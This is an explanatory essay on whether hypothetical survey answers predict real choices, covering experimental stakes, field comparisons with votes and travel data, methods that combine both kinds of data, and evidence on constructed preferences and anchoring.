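Economists argue for real stakes partly because imagined ones change the results. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies comparing hypothetical with real stakes in a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth. In 26 of them, hypothetical stakes shifted the typical value of at least one outcome. Economists also expect real stakes to make people more careful, so that their behaviour in an experiment better predicts their behaviour outside it. Janas and colleagues found that participants with real incentives spent 32% to 49% more time on each word of the instructions.

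More careful people should also give less erratic answers. Vernon Smith and James Walker reviewed 31 studies in 1993, and in nearly all of them outcomes were closer to the predictions of economic theory when the stakes were real. This is good evidence of care when there is a correct answer, such as the known competitive price in a market. A dictator game has no correct answer, so researchers often measure how widely the answers vary instead. This can mislead, because people can give the same answer, as many did by choosing equal splits in the hypothetical games, without revealing what they would do with real money.

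Gneezy thinks economists should normally keep paying participants, but objects to journals requiring it in every case. Payment can worsen performance even in simple tasks. In an experiment he published with Aldo Rustichini in 2000, people who received a small payment for solving intelligence-test questions did worse than unpaid participants, perhaps because the sum made the task seem unimportant. Very large payments can also worsen performance, because pressure may make people worse at tasks that need memory or creativity.

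Payment rules can confuse people too. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a payment method that makes honesty the best strategy for people reporting their beliefs. They gave participants the true probability, so an honest answer required no calculation. When they explained the incentives in detail, more than 40% of the answers were wrong and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. Participants were most honest when the explanation left out the numbers. A payment method can therefore be incentive-compatible in theory and still produce worse answers than a plain question.

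The Holt and Laury test has a similar problem, because some participants switch back and forth between the lotteries in ways that make little sense. Studies using the full list of ten choices often find no difference between men and women. When Charness, Gneezy and others gave each person only one of the ten choices, women were clearly more cautious. They argued that the single choice measured people's preferences better.

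Gneezy also suggests that real stakes are more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If so, hypothetical choices may be good enough for finding out whether a concern for fairness increases giving, but not by how much.

Hypothetical answers can get the direction of an effect wrong, as a vaccination study cited by Fitzgerald shows. Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found in 2024 that people who said they would get vaccinated were more likely to do it. But when the researchers offered a donation as an incentive, people became less likely to say they would get vaccinated and more likely to actually do so. A health agency that relied on the survey would have rejected an incentive that worked. One reversal doesn't show that such cases are common, but it does show that survey answers can correlate with behavior and still be wrong about the effect of a policy.

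The other objection to compulsory payment is that its cost keeps out researchers with little funding. Fitzgerald accepts this and recommends paying for a random selection of choices or participants. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In the £5 dictator game, a one-in-ten chance of payment had the same result as no payment. Janas and colleagues also paid only one participant in ten, for one randomly chosen part of the study, but participants with a chance of payment still behaved quite differently from the hypothetical group. This may be because more money was at stake, as a false claim in their study could add $10 to a person's earnings.

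### Why the average cannot reveal the effect

The vaccination study is an example of interactive hypothetical bias, in which hypothetical stakes change the effect of a treatment. Fitzgerald uses a simple equation to separate this from the usual measure of hypothetical bias:

Y = a + b₁D + b₂S + b₃DS

Y is the outcome, such as the price someone offers. D is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. The average prices in the earlier example of the plain and handmade mugs fix the four coefficients:

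| | Real stakes (S = 0) | Hypothetical stakes (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mug (D = 0) | a = $5 | a + b₂ = $6 |
| Handmade mug (D = 1) | a + b₁ = $7 | a + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = $6 |

The first column gives a = 5 and b₁ = 2, so "handmade" adds $2 when people really pay. The top row gives b₂ = 1, and the last cell then gives b₃ = −2. In the hypothetical column, the effect of "handmade" is b₁ + b₃, which is zero, so b₃ is the bias in the treatment effect.

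The usual measure compares average answers under hypothetical and real stakes. If a share q of participants see the handmade mug, the average bias is b₂ + q × b₃. If half of them see it, the average bias is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so the usual test misses the problem. If people instead overstate both prices by the same amount, the average is biased even though b₃ is zero.

Suppose a researcher varies only the stakes and uses only plain mugs. She finds a bias of +$1, which is b₂. A colleague who uses only handmade mugs finds −$1, which is b₂ + b₃. Both are right about their own mug, but neither can work out b₃ alone. Measuring b₃ requires a two-by-two design, in which people are randomly assigned to the four groups in the table, one for each combination of mug and stakes.

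The usual measure of hypothetical bias is enough for learning what people would pay for a plain mug, but researchers also use it to justify hypothetical stakes more generally. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited one or both of the studies by Brañas-Garza and others that found no average difference between hypothetical and real stakes for risk and patience. According to Fitzgerald, 15 of them did so to justify using purely hypothetical data.

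Hypothetical bias also affects comparisons between groups. If doctors become bolder when stakes are hypothetical and students don't, a hypothetical survey will get the difference between them wrong. Janas and colleagues compared men with women, richer with poorer people, graduates with non-graduates, and older with younger people on each of their three measures. In 6 of these 12 comparisons, hypothetical and real choices led to different conclusions. Dickinson similarly found that people who scored well on cognitive reflection were less likely than others to choose consistently to save the greater number when the deaths were imaginary, but more likely to do so when the money was real.

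The overall spread of answers also does not show how precisely a study measures an effect. If hypothetical stakes push the treated and untreated groups further apart but make the people within each group more alike, the answers as a whole can become more spread out even though the difference between the groups becomes easier to measure.

### Three experiments, analysed again

Fitzgerald looked for experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment and had published their data, and he re-analysed three. The first, by Smeralda Ceccato and colleagues, was a dictator game with €5 to divide. The money started in the dictator's own envelope in the "give" version and in the other person's in the "take" version. In the second, by Di Fang and colleagues, people chose whether to buy yogurt, either in a virtual-reality supermarket or from pictures and labels.

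The third was a task from Enke and colleagues' study in Nairobi that tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Each participant got a number made from digits of their birth year and phone number. They then said whether, for instance, light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate.

The estimates below come from the 2024 draft of Fitzgerald's paper. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

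| Outcome | Treatment | Average bias | Bias in the treatment effect (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money given | "Give" instead of "take" | +9.3 points (4.2 to 14.3) | −9.5 points (−19.7 to 0.6) |
| Chance of buying yogurt | Virtual reality | +18 points (10 to 26) | +5 points (−11 to 21) |
| Estimate from 0 to 100 | Anchor higher by 1 | +6.0 (1.5 to 10.6) | +0.02 (−0.13 to 0.16) |

All three average biases are clearly above zero, but none of the three interactions is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the one in the dictator game comes closest. If about half of the dictators saw each version, the estimates imply that hypothetical stakes raised gifts by about 14 points when the money started in the other person's envelope and by 4 or 5 points when it started in the dictator's own.

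The interaction in this experiment is as large as the average bias, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether the treatment effect really changed. Its size matters more than its sign, which depends on which version counts as the treatment. Fitzgerald stresses that the interaction and the average bias have opposite signs, but if he had measured the effect of "take" instead of "give", the interaction would have been +9.5.

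The contrast in the anchoring task is partly due to the units. Fitzgerald notes that the interaction is 99.7% smaller than the average bias, but the interaction measures the effect of moving the anchor by one point. Over the whole scale from 0 to 100, the estimate is about 2 points, with a range from −13 to 16. The average bias is also doubtful, because everyone answered the question without stakes before the paid one, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference.

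The equation is therefore a stronger argument than the re-analyses. It proves that a study of average bias can't rule out a change in a treatment effect, but the three experiments were too small to establish that such a change took place. In the first two, the standard error of the interaction was twice that of the average bias, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average bias would take about four times as many participants.

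### Which choices depend on the stakes

Most of the gaps appear where one option costs less in imagination than in reality. When the money is imaginary, people lose nothing by giving away £5, turning down a chance to lie for money, or entering a competition they might lose. Similarly, people work less for imaginary pay because only the effort is real. The gap is small or absent when people choose between $100 today and $110 next year, perhaps because neither option is both admirable and free. It is also small or absent in tests of reasoning, perhaps because people often get the answer wrong however hard they try.

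The explanation also fits the price surveys, but it was proposed after the results were known and fits some better than others. It predicts that paid and unpaid participants will behave alike with small gambles and differently with large ones only if small sums fail to hold people's attention. It can account for the mouse experiment only if people like to imagine themselves refusing to cause harm. Assuming that they like to imagine themselves as rescuers would have led to the opposite prediction.

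The evidence is strongest for gifts and honesty, where the gaps between hypothetical and real choices are large and in a direction that makes sense. Even there, a ten-point gap at £5 disappeared at £1. For patience and small gambles, average answers hardly changed in several studies when the stakes were hypothetical rather than real, but few experiments have directly tested whether hypothetical stakes distort the effect of a treatment. Fitzgerald suspects that some researchers who varied both the stakes and a treatment never reported the interaction, because such estimates are usually imprecise and journals prefer significant results.

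## Survey answers set against votes and purchases outside the laboratory

An experimenter can put £5 or a ticket stub at stake, but cannot raise a town's property tax or grant Swiss citizenship. To learn how people choose when the stakes are that high, researchers compare survey answers with votes, house purchases and trips that would have happened without the study. The people making these choices often knew the good well, and most did not know that researchers would study them.

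The drawback is that people are no longer randomly assigned to the survey or the real choice, as they were in the mug example. When a survey's result differs from that of a later referendum, the hypothetical question may be the cause, but different people may also have taken part, or a campaign may have changed minds in between.

These other errors can be large. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2013) compares official results with surveys about votes already cast. After each federal vote in Switzerland, interviewers phone about 1,000 eligible voters and ask how they voted. Over 184 votes between 1987 and 2007, the share reporting a yes differed from the official result by 4.7 percentage points on average. In the worst case, 72% said they had voted for better conditions for working mothers, but only 55% of the actual votes were in favour. Surveys also overstated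 support for whichever side had won. Funk could not fully separate false reports from differences between people who vote and people who answer such surveys. Neither source of error involves a hypothetical choice, so a gap of four or five points between a survey and a vote is weak evidence of hypothetical bias.

### Trips to lakes and prices of houses

Most field comparisons use goods, such as fishing lakes and clean air, that governments provide but people partly pay for in other ways. Researchers can estimate the value of a lake from what visitors spend to reach it. People who live further away pay more per trip and come less often, so distance serves the same purpose as the different prices in the mug table. Researchers can estimate the value of clean air by comparing the prices of similar houses in cleaner and dirtier districts.

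Richard Carson, who developed the theory of consequential surveys with Groves, led the best-known review of such comparisons. *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) covers 83 studies with 616 pairs of estimates, one from a survey and one from behaviour. The survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the behavioural one. This number is a mean ratio, like the calibration factors in laboratory studies, but later accounts sometimes misreport it. Murphy and colleagues, for example, call it a "strong correlation (0.89)".

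Correlation measures how closely survey and travel values move together, while the ratio measures their relative size. If three lakes are valued at $10, $20 and $30 in surveys and at $20, $40 and $60 from travel data, the correlation is 1 but the ratio is 0.5. The review also reported correlations, which happen to be close to the ratios, so the two are easy to confuse. The table uses figures from Carson, Flores and colleagues (1995), an earlier draft of the same paper.

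| Comparisons included | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 616 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Without the smallest and largest 5% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| One average per study | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Surveys and behaviour produced similar rankings of goods, but the survey values were somewhat lower. Only 5% of survey values were more than twice the corresponding behavioural estimates, and Carson and colleagues concluded that halving survey values would almost always move them further from those estimates.

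Most of these studies compare survey answers with a calculated value rather than an actual payment, so low survey answers do not necessarily contradict the experiments, in which people usually said they would pay more than they did. Suppose a travel study counts only fuel and values a visit to a lake at $20. If including the visitors' time triples the cost of every trip, the estimated value of a visit rises to $60. A survey answer of $30 then goes from 50% too high to 50% too low, although the visitors' behavior has not changed. Many studies of single sites put no value on travel time, while most studies of several sites did. Survey estimates were about 20% below the single-site estimates and about 30% below the multiple-site estimates. They were nearly 40% below estimates from house prices and similar data.

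One of the 83 studies was designed to show how much such decisions matter, and by varying the analysts' assumptions it produced four of the ten largest ratios in the review and seven of the ten smallest. The average also depends on which estimate is the numerator. Dividing the estimates based on behaviour by those from surveys gives a mean of 5.67 but a median of 1.34, because a few huge ratios pull up the mean, as they did in the laboratory studies.

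In 48 of the comparisons, the benchmark was a real or simulated market in the good. The average ratio for these was close to 1 after Carson and colleagues removed extreme values, but some of the markets gave people a reason to pay less than the good was worth to them. The review also left out private goods, which supply much of the experimental evidence. It therefore does not refute the laboratory findings, and it is better evidence that surveys can rank lakes and parks sensibly than that their dollar values are accurate.

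Carson and colleagues similarly distinguished *criterion validity*, whether a survey recovers the true value, from *convergent validity*, whether two imperfect measures agree. Researchers can test criterion validity only if they know the true value.

### Surveys before a referendum

A binding referendum is a simpler benchmark, because researchers can count the votes without valuing anyone's time. It is also fairer than a donation. In a Norwegian study that Carson and colleagues describe, only 10% of people who said they would pay to join an environmental group did so when asked a month later. As in the earlier wetland example, people had a reason to promise too much and then let others pay. In a survey about borrowing money to improve water quality, by contrast, 70% to 75% said they would vote for the measure, and 73% of the actual votes were in favour.

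*Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compared survey choices with votes in a later binding referendum, keeping the good and the information about it the same in both. An earlier conference version, *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* (Johnston and Joglekar, 2005), reported no evidence of hypothetical bias.

In *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, Vossler and Watson (2013) made a similar comparison and also asked people whether they thought the survey would matter. In November 2010 the town of Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax surcharge to pay for open space, recreation and other local public goods. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid stirring up opposition, so the researchers could send most of their questionnaires before newspapers covered it. Only 6% of people in this first wave knew that a referendum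 was coming. The researchers then used official records to keep only respondents who had voted.

The figures in the table come from the slides of a talk on the study, Vossler and Watson, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*.

| Group | Number | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual voters | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 478 | 50.7% |
| Thought the survey might influence policy | 370 | 57.4% |
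| Thought it would have no influence | 91 | 25.6% |

The survey was only three points too low for the town as a whole, but it was 9 to 11 points too low in three of the six precincts, and these differences were statistically significant. When Vossler and Watson left out the people who thought the survey would have no influence, the survey results did not differ significantly from the official results in any precinct. They concluded that surveys predict votes well among people who believe their answers count.

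Leaving out the doubters cut the average error in the precinct results from about 6 points to 4, but it made the result for the whole town slightly worse, turning an error of −3 points into one of +4. The comparison also has a flaw that more respondents would not fix. The official count includes the doubters' votes, and because the ballot was secret, nobody can check how they voted. If they mostly voted no, as they did in the survey, then their survey answers were truthful, and the researchers were comparing the town's believers with the whole town.

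The doubters' answers do resemble those in Appalachia, where people who dismissed the survey were not willing to pay anything for stormwater management. The Middleborough doubters' estimated willingness to pay was −$8.71 a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with $28.31 for everyone else. In both places, it is unclear whether people first doubted the survey or first disliked the proposal.

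### Swiss votes on who may become a citizen

A referendum on one proposal shows whether a survey gets the level of support right, but not whether it identifies the reasons for that support. To test the second, researchers need many real votes on proposals that differ in known ways. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held such votes, by secret ballot, on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, command of German and degree of integration.

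*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to estimate how much each characteristic affected an applicant's chances. Origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, randomly assigning each to one of five designs with ten screens of invented applicants. A *vignette* described the applicant in a short paragraph, and a *conjoint* design listed the characteristics in a table. People saw applicants singly or in pairs and accepted or rejected each one, except in a paired "forced-choice" design, where they had to choose between the two. To match the original electorate, the researchers analyzed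 only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. A separate group of students and staff at a university in Zurich completed the forced-choice design.

Each error in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between an effect estimated from the survey and the same effect estimated from the votes. The correlation is between the rejection rates that the two sets of effects predict for the real applicants.

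| Design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Pairs in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university group | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

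The best design, which showed applicants in pairs in a table, reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. This is impressive for a survey held more than ten years after the votes, on a subject where many people might hide their views. The design that described an applicant in a single paragraph looked most like the official leaflet but did much worse, and none of its estimated effects of origin was statistically distinguishable from zero.

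Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that people shown one applicant at a time paid less attention. Someone who accepts everybody shows no effect of origin, so a larger share of such people makes every estimated effect smaller. If that share rises from 56% to 72%, only 28% of people reject anyone, down from 44%, and the effects should shrink by about a third, other things being equal. That is too little to explain why the penalty for origin nearly vanished. People may also find it more awkward to reject a lone Turkish applicant than to treat two applicants differently. The researchers did not design the study to distinguish between these explanations.

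Even the best design implied that voters would reject 21% of applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. In Fitzgerald's terms, the average was badly wrong but the treatment effects were nearly right, the reverse of the handmade mug case. Hypothetical bias may not explain the whole 16-point gap, because the people who agreed to take part may have been more welcoming than the voters of a decade earlier.

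Of the five designs, forced choice is the most similar to the comparisons used to train AI models. It estimated the effect of origin well but overstated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland by 21 points. When people must choose between two similar applicants, a characteristic that would rarely have changed their vote can determine which one they pick.

A simpler explanation for the university group's poor result is that its members were not the people who had voted. They did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and they may have been truthful. Predicting one group's behaviour from another group's answers can produce an error that looks just like hypothetical bias.

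### Using each kind of data to correct the other

Real choices also have a weakness, because their causes can be hard to identify. Suppose people in poor health are more likely to have stopped working. Illness may have made them stop, but people who never much liked their jobs may also have taken less care of their health. A survey can avoid this problem by asking the same person what she would do in good health and in poor health, but her answers are hypothetical.

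Economists have tried to combine survey answers with data on actual behavior since at least the early 1990s. Cameron (1992), in *Combining contingent valuation and travel cost data*, fitted a single model of preferences to survey answers and actual trips. The trips show what people do at the costs they face, and the survey adds situations they have not faced. The approach assumes that the same preferences produced both sets of data. Later work relaxed this assumption, for example by allowing what people say and what they do to differ, but only because they had poor information when they answered.

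Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use the answers only to sort people into types, so the answers need not be accurate. Someone who gives a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage differs from someone who says 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate. The researchers then compare the actual choices of people who gave the same answers but ended up in different situations.

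In an invented example, 100 people later fell ill and 100 stayed healthy. Before anyone fell ill, half of the 200 said they would probably keep working whatever happened, and half said they would probably stop if they became ill.

| Earlier answer | Ill people | Of these, out of work | Healthy people | Of these, out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep working | 20 | 30% | 80 | 20% |
| Would stop | 80 | 60% | 20 | 50% |

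In total, 54% of the ill people and 26% of the healthy people are out of work, a difference of 28 points. But within each row the difference is only 10 points. Since the two types are equally common, the method gives each row half the weight:

- if everyone were ill: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%
- if everyone were healthy: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

The estimated effect of illness is therefore 10 points, and the other 18 come from differences between the people who fell ill and those who did not. The calculation does not use people's stated probabilities as predictions, so it would give the same result if everyone had overstated them by the same amount.

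The method needs strong assumptions about what the survey answers reveal. The traits that affect both health and work must also shape the answers, and the answers must reveal those traits fully enough to tell the types of people apart. Among people with the same traits, who falls ill must be unrelated to who would stop working anyway. There must also be ill and healthy people of every type. If a factory closes after the survey, putting people out of work and damaging their health, the earlier answers cannot correct for it.

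The survey and the record of real choices often cover different people, so researchers cannot match answers to choices. In the example, they would know that 54% of ill people are out of work and that 80% of ill people belong to the second type, but not how many ill people of each type are out of work. The share of people who would be out of work if everyone were ill is 34% if none of the first type are out of work when ill, and 71% if all of them are. Méango and colleagues derive the narrowest range that such data allow and show how further information can narrow it.

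A method that combines stated answers with actual choices has been applied to the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. In 2016, some participants under 65 estimated their chance of working two years later in different states of health, and in 2018 the survey recorded their actual health and whether they were working. The stated answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices gave a smaller effect, which varied with age. The combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. If the method's assumptions hold, the main error in this case came from what people imagined rather than from hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

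### When behaviour is the wrong standard

All these methods treat the real choice as the thing to predict. That makes sense for a town that wants to know whether a tax will pass, but less so for finding out what would be good for people or what they would want on reflection, because people make mistakes in real choices too. Carson and colleagues mention lake users who do not know that the water contains an invisible toxin. Their trips show what they would pay for a lake they believe is clean, and a survey that told them about the toxin might come closer to what the lake is worth to them. A family may also return to the same lake every summer out of habit, without considering a better one nearby.

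The secret ballot in the Swiss votes probably recorded voters' feelings about Turkish applicants more faithfully than an interview would have. But the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and some voters may have believed in that principle even though they didn't follow it when they voted. Those voters could have accepted a Turkish applicant in a survey without lying.

In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued that online platforms infer what users want from what they click on and how long they stay, but that people often act on impulses they don't endorse. Increased use can therefore mean that a platform has become more valuable to its users or only that it has become harder to stop using.

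A stripped-down version of their argument needs only one user and one number. She opens a video app to watch a clip that is worth 5 points to her. Later clips are worth nothing, and every clip costs her 1 point in lost time. After each clip, impulse carries her on to the next with probability p, and otherwise she stops. She then watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average, so

average benefit = 5 − 1/(1 − p)

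If p is 0.5, she watches two clips and gains 3 points. If the app becomes more tempting and p rises to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 5 points. If the app instead offers ten clips worth 5 points each and she watches them all by choice, she gains 40 points. The viewing data show ten clips in the last two cases, so the platform cannot determine from any amount of such data whether she is 5 points worse off or 40 points better off.

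A 2025 audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues suggests that the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with is a practical problem. They compared posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm with the latest posts from accounts that users followed, and asked users about both. The algorithm favoured angry political posts that were hostile to the other side, but users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility.

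Users may have understated how much they enjoy hostile posts, as Funk's results on sensitive topics suggest. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the two measures disagree than that either one is right. The same uncertainty affects clicks and return visits by users of AI products. Researchers can sometimes help settle it by also looking at choices people make away from the temptation. Someone who watches ten clips every night and then sets a daily limit of two has made two real choices, but the viewing data from before the limit contain only the first.

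## Experiments in which the preference depends on the question

The woman who sets a limit on her video app seems to know what she wants, even if she has trouble sticking to it. But on many matters, people may have no settled preference for a survey or purchase to reveal, as Payne's study of environmental programmes suggested. When people form a preference while answering a question, psychologists call it a constructed preference, and they have found signs of such preferences even in choices with real money at stake.

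### A student who put the higher price on the bet he didn't want

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people often choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. One participant, a college student whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, had these two bets, with points that would convert into money:

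| Bet | Win | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | +386 |
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | +385 |

One participant chose three times between two bets, a likely win and a long shot, and took the likely win every time. The experimenter also asked him for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet. He said 400 points for the likely win all three times, and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot.

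Standard theories of choice rule this out. If both answers depend only on how much he values each bet, he should put the higher price on the bet he prefers to play.

In the first of three experiments, 173 students made imaginary choices between such bets and priced them about an hour later. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely win. In the last experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. The experimenter explained at length why an honest price was in their interest, reminded them of their earlier answers and let them change their minds before the final round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed their preference at least once.

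The table shows how often people's prices contradicted their choices in these two experiments and among the paid and unpaid participants in Grether and Plott's 1979 study.

| Study | Stakes | Contradicted after choosing the likely win | Contradicted after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first experiment | Imagined | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, last experiment | Real | 56% | 11% |
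| Grether and Plott | Imagined | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott | Real | 70% | 13% |

Carelessness alone would not make the contradictions so lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit their results to a model in which people had one true preference and made random errors when choosing and pricing, but no error rates could reproduce the figures. In Grether and Plott's study, payment made reversals more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lost money on average.

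An experimenter can exploit someone with these preferences. Suppose the student buys the long shot for 550 points, the last price he gave for it. He then swaps it for the likely win, which he prefers, and sells that for 400. He now owns neither bet and is 150 points poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students whose preferences had reversed and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that both their choices and their prices reflected how they felt.

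### Whether the choice or the price is wrong

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people priced a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. Long shots need a large adjustment, and people stop too soon. A choice between two bets has no such obvious starting point.

Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. People chose the likely win 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when it had the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected which bet people priced higher but had almost no relation to which one they chose. The same people therefore weighed different features of the bets when choosing than when pricing.

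Another possible explanation was that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no consistent set of values could describe their choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a sure payment between the two prices, which for the student might be 475 points. His answers to two further choices would show where the inconsistency came from. The last column gives the share of reversals in their study that followed each pattern.

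| Likely win or sure payment? | Long shot or sure payment? | Source of the reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | Sure payment | Price of long shot too high | 65.5% |
| Likely win | Sure payment | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |
| Sure payment | Long shot | Circular choices | 10.0% |
| Likely win | Long shot | Price of likely win too low | 6.1% |

Tversky and colleagues concluded that people overprice long shots because answering in dollars makes them give more weight to the dollar amounts. They found a similar reversal without any gambling. Most people chose a smaller, sooner payment over a larger, later one, but put a higher price on the larger one.

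Tversky and colleagues also dealt with a technical objection. The proof that honest bidding is best in the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure holds for a mug, but it holds for a bet only if people maximise expected utility. The researchers used a simpler rule, under which participants might play whichever bet of a pair they had priced higher. Only the order of the two prices mattered, and people still chose one bet while pricing the other higher.

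Nine in ten reversals did not involve circular choices, so people might still have settled preferences between bets but be bad at turning them into prices. However, choices were also an imperfect guide to preferences, because people choosing between bets largely ignored how much bigger one prize was than the other.

### Real prices that depend on a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested products such as wine and chocolates, which may be easier to value than bets. They showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Students said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether a student's yes-or-no answer or stated maximum would count, and the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak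 procedure was used for the maximum. Students could buy at most one product.

The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16.09. Across the six products, students whose numbers were in the top half offered 57% to 107% more than those in the bottom half. The numbers had acted as anchors, like those in the Nairobi experiment. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product was better without knowing how much either was worth to them.

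Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary bottle. If her number is 25, she could say yes or no to paying $25. If she says yes, she will stay consistent with that answer and price the rare bottle above $25 too. They call this pattern coherent arbitrariness because her answers are orderly but their starting point could easily have been different.

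They tested the idea on an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. Participants heard a sample before saying how much they would have to be paid to listen, so they knew what they would be hearing. In one experiment, where payments were several dollars, people priced three lengths of the noise, up to ten minutes, starting with either the shortest or the longest. The figures are the average payments they demanded.

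| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

In each row, people asked for more money as the noise got longer, as we would expect if they knew what their discomfort was worth. But people who started with the shortest noise asked for more for 300 seconds than the others asked for 600. People with social security numbers above the median also asked for more, $5.76 on average compared with $3.55 for the rest, even though the stakes were ten times those in an earlier version.

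An auction didn't remove the effect of the first price people considered. Groups of six to eight people considered a payment of either 10 cents or $1, then bid for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise. Over nine rounds, bids within each group became more alike, but the gap between the 10-cent and $1 groups did not narrow. Those who were paid to listen earned an average of 8 cents per sound in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. A researcher who saw only one group might have mistaken the price in that group for the true one.

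People with high and low anchors gave the noise a similar rank in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. In another experiment, the anchor was an arbitrary length of time, and the alternative to the noise was a drink of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. So people lacked a fixed rate of exchange even when the choice didn't involve money.

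People may not know whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if paid $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

### How well the anchoring result has held up

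Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. In the original, people who had considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, 50% more than the 39.8 cents asked by those who had considered 10 cents. In Bologna the averages were 25.2 and 19.6 cents, a 29% difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.25). Both teams had counted every price above 100 cents as 101, and without that adjustment the Bologna difference disappeared.

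Maniadis and colleagues used the result to make a wider point about surprising findings. Before a study, suppose an idea has a probability π of being true. If it is true, the study will detect it with probability w, and if it is false, the study will appear to support it with probability α. After a positive result, the probability that the idea is true is

wπ / (wπ + α(1 − π))

With π = 0.10, w = 0.80 and α = 0.05, a positive result raises the probability to 64%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 97%. A single striking experiment therefore deserves less confidence than its p-value suggests, and replications are very valuable.

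Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure. In percentage terms, its results were consistent both with no effect and with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. The anchor's effect, relative to the effect of making the noise longer, was about as large as in the original. Simonsohn and colleagues also found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the original series of experiments.

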